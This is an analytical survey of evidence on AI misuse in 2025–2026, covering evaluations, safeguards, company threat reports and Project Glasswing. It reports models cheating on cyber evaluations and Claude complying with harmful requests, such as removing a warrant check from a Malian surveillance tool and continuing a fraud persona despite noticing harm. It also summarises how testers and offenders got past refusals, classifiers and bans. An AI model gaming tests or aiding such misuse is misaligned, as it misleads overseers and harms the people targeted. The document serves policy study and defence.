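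These measurements can be too high or too low. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can raise a model's score above its actual hacking skill. The institute has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so a test with a low limit may underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

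Tests run without safeguards also indicate what capabilities people may soon be able to download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the shorter gap holds, an open-weight model could match it on cyber tasks by the middle of 2027.

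### The Mythos test on classified systems

A test on real computer systems is less artificial than a simulation, but the systems' owners may reveal little about the results, as happened when Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on classified government systems in 2026.

Senator Mark Warner mentioned the test at a Senate hearing on 11 June. Citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, he said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

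*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a more limited account, which an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The agencies ran the test through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative to secure critical software. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes a red-team exercise rather than a breach by outsiders. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

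The two accounts describe different capabilities. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it, and may then have to get past other defences to reach anything valuable. Neither account reports how many systems were tested or what skilled people would have found in the same time without Mythos, so neither can show uplift.

In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models for security work. If they are right, Mythos added less risk than Warner's description suggests. However, they wrote the letter to oppose government restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the difference between Mythos and other models.

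### Biology tests and capability thresholds

Developers use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members' safety frameworks refer to "enabling capability thresholds". A model reaches such a threshold when its abilities could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed it without additional safeguards.

Such a threshold describes a danger, for example a model that could help a novice recreate a known pathogen. The developer still has to choose tests and decide in advance what scores would count as reaching the threshold.

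Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

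Specialists can check a model's answers about a known pathogen against established science. For a novel weapon there are no established answers, and nobody could responsibly build the weapon to see whether the model was right. Testers therefore have to test related abilities, such as planning harmless research.

A small improvement in those abilities could also cause a large jump in the dangerous one. If a project has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole project about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the project about 60% of the time. A developer that tested only individual steps would see scores rise by less than a fifth, even though the model had become more than five times as likely to finish the project.

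High scores have also become harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found capabilities improving rapidly in every area it tested and models quickly passing human experts' scores. Scoring above experts makes it harder to argue that a model is safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous, as the Active Site trial illustrated. A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous ability can add safeguards as though the model had it, or fund a slower experiment that might settle the question.

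### The covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested what a malicious customer could get from AI platforms with safeguards on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). Investigators chose two scenarios with the help of experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and published the results without identifying which platform produced which plan.

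All four platforms produced attack plans with specific targets and methods in less than 12 hours. Each platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards every time, using techniques that were already common.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the information was sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The experts included the commander of a city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The plans still contained mistakes. One put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked walls near the targets, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

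The investigators tested each platform only once, so the results can't show how often the safeguards work. If safeguards stopped half of all such attempts, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time. But a determined attacker can try more than once, so a safeguard that often works may still fail. The investigators also did not test whether a company that suspended a real plotter's account would alert the police in time.

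GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This would save a lot of time, but no comparison group tried to write the same plans using only the internet. The test therefore shows that the platforms provided harmful help, but it does not measure uplift. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that even expert-level instructions may add little to what people can find with a search engine.

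Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, said that unless Congress acted, someone would eventually use AI to carry out a major attack. The test can't support such a confident forecast, because the investigators never had to obtain materials, build anything or avoid arrest. Making a homemade bomb takes less skill than making a virus, so a written plan may remove more of the difficulty for a bomber. But people have carried out bombings without AI for generations, and the test does not show how many more would succeed with it.

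ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, but GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out how much difference this made. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each new model safer.

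### Filtering the training data

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) sorts current practice into five kinds of measures. Data filtering and post-training change what a model knows or how it responds. Monitoring and access control restrict how people use it. Pre-release evaluations help a developer decide which safeguards the model needs and on what terms to release it.

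Data filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model does not learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment on filtering out knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They then acted as attackers and tried to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material.

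The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have tended to fail within a few dozen steps. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, but a better-funded attacker could train for longer. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing information from the remaining data.

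Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models because its effects are built into the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without monitoring and quickly undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The University of Oxford, whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, notes that many governments worry about the lack of safeguards for openly available models.

Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Later studies of a different kind of model found that the protection may not last, so this claim is too strong for filtering in general.

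Those studies looked at biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of open-weight models such as Evo 2 filter out data on dangerous pathogens. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a method for testing whether such filtering withstands an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may remain in the model's inner layers, where common techniques can recover it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that filtering open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning.

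One possible explanation for the difference is that dangerous organisms share many features with harmless relatives. A model that has learned those features from the harmless organisms may need only a little more data to learn the rest, but a language model may have far fewer clues to a laboratory procedure it has never read about.

A language model trained on well-filtered data could still become dangerous if it is used in an agent that can search the internet for the missing information. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* points out that filtering also has to happen before training. A developer that learns after training that a subject is dangerous has to use another safeguard or pay to retrain the model.

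### Training models to refuse

Post-training is much easier to revise. After a model has learned from a large collection of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad responses, often using human feedback. The model learns to refuse harmful requests, although much of the knowledge needed to answer them may still be in its weights.

The repeat test of Amazon's model suggested that this training can work well against ordinary requests. But the content filters had also been updated, so the test could not separate their effect from that of the training.

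Refusal training is less reliable against people who look for ways around it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. It adds that safeguards were improving but protection still varied between companies. One way to measure improvement is to record how long a red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The longer it takes, the fewer attackers are likely to succeed, unless someone publishes a working jailbreak.

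The model also has to judge a user's purpose from what the user writes. A biologist and a terrorist may ask for the same information, and the terrorist can pretend to be a biologist. A model trained to refuse whenever there is any doubt will also refuse many doctors, researchers and students.

### Controlling access and monitoring use

Access control helps establish who a user is by drawing on information from outside the conversation. A developer can verify a customer's identity or employer and make some capabilities available only through a trusted access programme. The model then does not have to judge from a single message whether someone who claims to be a biologist is one.

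Such limits protect less if people can build an equivalent tool themselves. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that agents can, restricting access to a tool achieves little once its makers have published how it works.

Monitoring lets a developer respond to what customers do after they get access. A common method uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check a user's requests or the model's answers for signs of misuse. According to GovAI, a developer can flag users whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks, then warn them, temporarily reduce their access or ban them.

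Bans matter because they limit how many times someone can try to get past a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get harmful help, and the attempts are independent. Someone who can make 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer bans people after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. But if the person can open ten accounts and make five attempts on each, it rises to about 39%. Monitoring therefore works better when the developer can recognise banned customers who come back.

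Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and share successful methods. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Someone who already has such a jailbreak may need only one attempt, so the developer would see few warning signs before the system gave a harmful answer.

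Classifiers also flag honest users by mistake. Suppose 100 out of ten million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be malicious. Automatically banning everyone it flagged would be unfair to thousands of people. A second check could reduce the errors, but if employees had to read the conversations, customers would lose some privacy.

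There is some evidence that monitoring works in practice. Anthropic said that it had disrupted the activity in every case described in its September 2026 threat report, and that it had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security organisation, concludes that the risks in the report remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. However, a company can only report the misuse it detects, so these cases do not show what share of attempts Anthropic's monitoring misses.

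## Malicious use observed on deployed systems

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002, and banned the group's accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

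The hackers built a control program that gave work to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, and approved which data to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

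Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If AI does 90% of the work, one person can do what would otherwise take ten. At 80%, one person can do the work of five, and at 50%, the work of two. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI, which matches the top of the company's range. But the percentage covers only the attacks, not the preparation. Klein also said that people had built the control program and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

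Some outside experts doubted even that. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science for its article *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that ordinary automation could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's independence. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought it was new and worrying that AI had largely coordinated them.

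Others complained that they could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

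Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. If she is right, GTG-1002 is poor evidence of how groups that want to stay hidden operate, since they would avoid services where Anthropic could find them.

### A year of banned hacking accounts

Judging whether misuse is getting worse requires data on more than one campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques, so the sample was not random.

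Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the hacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors, but then someone who had built working malware and had no known victim would score zero. With addition, that person still gets a score above zero, and a high score marks a case that deserves attention, whether or not an attack succeeded.

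The 54 people who used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may exist because the scoring gives heavy weight to lateral movement. Technical skill was a weaker guide to risk than analysts might expect, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of a person's score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think its use of AI to link the stages of an attack set it apart.

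The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If the mix of offenders had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 around the midpoint of the study and then expanded its detection of autonomous attacks.

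The way people used Claude also changed. Searching for user accounts inside a target's systems became 8.9% more common, while phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) became 8.6% less common. This could reflect a real shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but it could also mean that Anthropic got better at detecting live attacks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that risky uses exist than of how fast they are growing.

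### Espionage and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes individual cases in far more detail than the study of banned accounts does, but Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

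AI helped at every stage of this operation. When security software began to detect the group's malware, AI agents altered the malware until it evaded detection. Detecting an attacker's tools normally gives defenders some time, because the attacker has to build new ones. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

Microsoft had described part of the campaign, a way of reaching people through hotel wifi, in July 2026. Its account is useful evidence from a second company that such attacks took place, but it cannot confirm how much of the work Claude did.

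The criminal cases show a similar gain in speed. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. ShinyHunters was already notorious for large thefts, so AI appears to have sped up an established criminal business.

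Another extortionist, a Russian speaker, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person or group later attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach it failed. The case shows that criminals will work to get restricted models, as the argument for containment assumes.

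Both groups of extortionists also stole access keys from Anthropic's customers. They could then run their attacks at the customers' expense, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate business. A developer that carefully vets its customers can still serve criminals who use stolen keys.

Perhaps the clearest example of what one person can do is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. Working alone with stolen keys, the activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would previously have needed teams, but it did not base this judgement on a comparison with similar activists who had no AI.

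### New abilities or faster versions of old ones

OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report concluded that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster, and did not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique either, but Anthropic argues that cheaper labour makes it worthwhile to attack victims who previously offered too little reward.

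Lowering the cost of attacks could do a lot of damage, even without new techniques. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $10,000 in skilled labour and has a 10% chance of earning $50,000. The criminal loses $5,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000, and every organisation of that size becomes worth attacking.

There are also signs that AI is giving attackers new abilities. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. Six months later, Google found criminals with a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI.

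The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), their errors probably interfered, and the software's maker has since fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google's early discovery may also have prevented the attack. The case is evidence that AI has made criminals more capable, but not that it has led them to do more harm.

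Anthropic found a more sustained effort by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group ran an automated project that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Some may not be real flaws, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. OpenAI's October 2025 conclusion may therefore already be out of date for the most capable hackers, even if it still describes most offenders.

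### Surveillance and propaganda

Some governments have used AI against their own people. In Mali, a single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform was meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One part of it compiles a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part at the consultant's request.

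Anthropic notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented how Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. The intelligence service could presumably have hired programmers instead of using AI, but fewer people are in a position to object or refuse when one person can build a national surveillance system. Davidson and colleagues feared this loss in their work on AI-enabled coups.

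By banning the consultant's account, Anthropic could only stop further help with the platform's design. The ban did not shut the platform down, because it runs on the service's own computers and uses a local AI model.

Governments and their supporters also used Claude for propaganda, with less obvious success. Most content in the nine influence operations Anthropic describes attracted little or no genuine attention. For example, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but Anthropic found few signs that real people engaged with them. Propaganda reached the largest audiences when state broadcasters distributed it.

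OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. According to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026), the effort to stir up hostility to data centres "achieved basically nothing".

These failures do not contradict the experiments in which AI out-persuaded skilled people. AI makes articles easier to write, but a propagandist still has to find readers before persuading anyone.

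### Fraud through dating apps

Fraudsters can attract victims by creating a place where people come to talk. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people. Once users ran out of credits, they had to buy more to keep matching and sending messages.

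Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a person could write 1,000 messages in a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to match it. Before AI, the labour involved in romance fraud limited how many victims a fraudster could deceive at once.

The studio still hired people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude could not do this convincingly. There was roughly one real person for every three AI personas, and users had no way to tell which was which.

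Claude could not readily detect the fraud from a single conversation, because the studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companionship app. In a few conversations sampled by Anthropic, the model's reasoning identified possible harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but it continued to play its role. The evidence of fraud was mostly in the payments, the advertising and the number of accounts, which Claude did not see.

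OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also includes romance scam cases, so the problem is not limited to one company's model. Anthropic's count of the people who talked to the personas is a good measure of the fraud's scale, but the company does not report how much money they lost.

### Biological research and uncertain intent

The biology cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes five in which working scientists, several with links to state institutions, evaded its ban on use from certain countries. It does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds the names of the countries and institutions.

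In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Such research is dual-use because it can also help scientists develop vaccines. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

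Anthropic traced the request to an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI. It banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' models. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results. The classifier had worked as designed on the original request, but it could not stop the researchers from taking blocked questions elsewhere.

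In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. The safeguards seem to have reduced the quality of the help without preventing it.

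A third user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes weaken a virus also reveals which ones make it dangerous.

The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as new painkillers. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in official progress reports. This might suggest a hidden weapons programme, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished work. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this research through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

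No classifier could have determined these people's intentions from their requests alone. Even asking them might not have helped, because they may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's real purpose.

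Anthropic says the five cases are evidence of dual-use research by state-linked scientists who routinely evade its controls, not "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who its users are as well as what they ask, and favours trusted access for advanced biology.

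These scientists already had training, and some probably had access to dangerous viruses, so the Active Site trial of novices is weak evidence of how much AI could help them. Their skill also makes it harder to judge how much Claude helped, since they could have done much of the work without it, though more slowly.

### Weapons and physical attacks

The intent was clearer in the conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

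Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. It notes that people in its weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and equipment, and used Claude in place of software engineers. This pattern resembles the Mali case more than the usual scenario of a novice learning everything from a chatbot.

People have also used chatbots before carrying out attacks. On 1 January 2025, a US Army special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four others. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

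Neither attack came close to the 50 deaths or serious injuries in Casper's definition of major AI-enabled terrorism. The cases show that attackers turn to AI for help, but it is unclear whether that help made either attack possible or more destructive. The soldier had military training, and both men could have found information about explosives without a chatbot.

### Misuse that companies do not see or publish

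Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies, which control the records and the decision to publish. They have reasons to exaggerate and to hide things. A dramatic case can show that a company is vigilant and help sell security software. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for instance, warns of autonomous attacks while promoting a Google product to defend against them.

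Admissions of failure are more credible because they make the company look worse. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude helped with surveillance in China over many sessions without any intervention, and that many requests from Iran for surveillance software got past its safeguards. Such admissions are good evidence that safeguards fail, but not of how often they do.

Two selection effects bias company reports of misuse in opposite directions. Companies publish their most striking cases, which makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. But they also catch careless offenders more easily than careful ones, which makes it look less sophisticated. If half of all offenders were careful, and a company detected 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones, nine in ten of the offenders it knew about would be careless, and it could easily underestimate those it missed.

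Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model for pictures, so none of those companies could have understood the whole fraud from its own records.

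Some of the offenders Anthropic caught were also running local models, whose use AI companies cannot see. One was a Chinese military researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences. If better safeguards push more offenders to local models, companies could report less misuse each year even as total misuse grows.

A lack of known cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may explain this, but Mythos also had few users, and the public had had access to Fable for less than three months when the period ended.

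The largest gap is the lack of any comparison with what offenders would have done without AI. Anthropic's estimates of uplift rely on its investigators' sense of how many people a task would normally take. Records held by victims and police could provide a better test. ShinyHunters, for example, was stealing data before it used AI agents, so researchers could compare the number of victims, the time each theft took and the money it extorted before and after the change.

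## Case evidence on staged release and vetted access

The histories of individual releases offer some evidence of what staged release and vetted access achieve. They show what developers withheld and for how long, what defenders did with that time, and how the capability spread anyway.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared its use for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile it worked with outside researchers to study possible misuse and ways to detect the model's text. In August two young researchers published their own model of the same size as the full version, so the delay kept such a model from the public for about six months.

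When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start because propagandists had more trouble finding readers than producing fluent text, as the fake news sites of 2026 suggest.

Meta vetted recipients instead of delaying release. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Vetting is fragile because a single leak can make the weights available to anyone. If a thousand recipients each had a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 99%.

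Anthropic and OpenAI now give vetted users access through a service and keep the weights themselves, so they can close a dishonest user's account.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

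Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it publicly. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

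Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

The Firefox figures come closest to measuring uplift, because the same organisation searched two versions of the same program. But Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search. Outsiders cannot count the repairs made by most other partners. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own software, the repairs do not appear in Anthropic's public figures.

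Open-source software is easier to follow. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and it publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's count for all its models and all levels of severity was:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
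| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the reports directly, without review by an outside firm, so some of those may be false alarms.

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws. This was partly because many of the reports were recent, and the software industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes the details of a flaw. But labour was already short in May, when a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months later, the bottleneck was still the number of people available to check findings, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

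Businesses using a weaker model fixed flaws faster than open-source maintainers fixed those that Mythos found. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for Anthropic's business customers, businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It did not report how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so they may not be comparable with those that Mythos found. Even so, a defender with engineers and a public model may fix more flaws than one with a restricted model and nobody to write the repairs.

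### The dispute over the results

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since April to see whether its claims were overhyped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and calls this "a staggering failure" compared with the 37,966 findings.

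That comparison is too harsh. Anthropic's own total is 629 fixes, and maintainers cannot fix the tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has yet reported to them. By Garrity's figures, Anthropic also added nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries after early September, which left little time to fix them. KIberblick checked his numbers against Anthropic's and concluded that some of the criticism was justified but some rested on a misreading.

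Garrity also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, of which attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers found them, so its success would also result in few exploited flaws. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing.

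His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl and received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, the curl project had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

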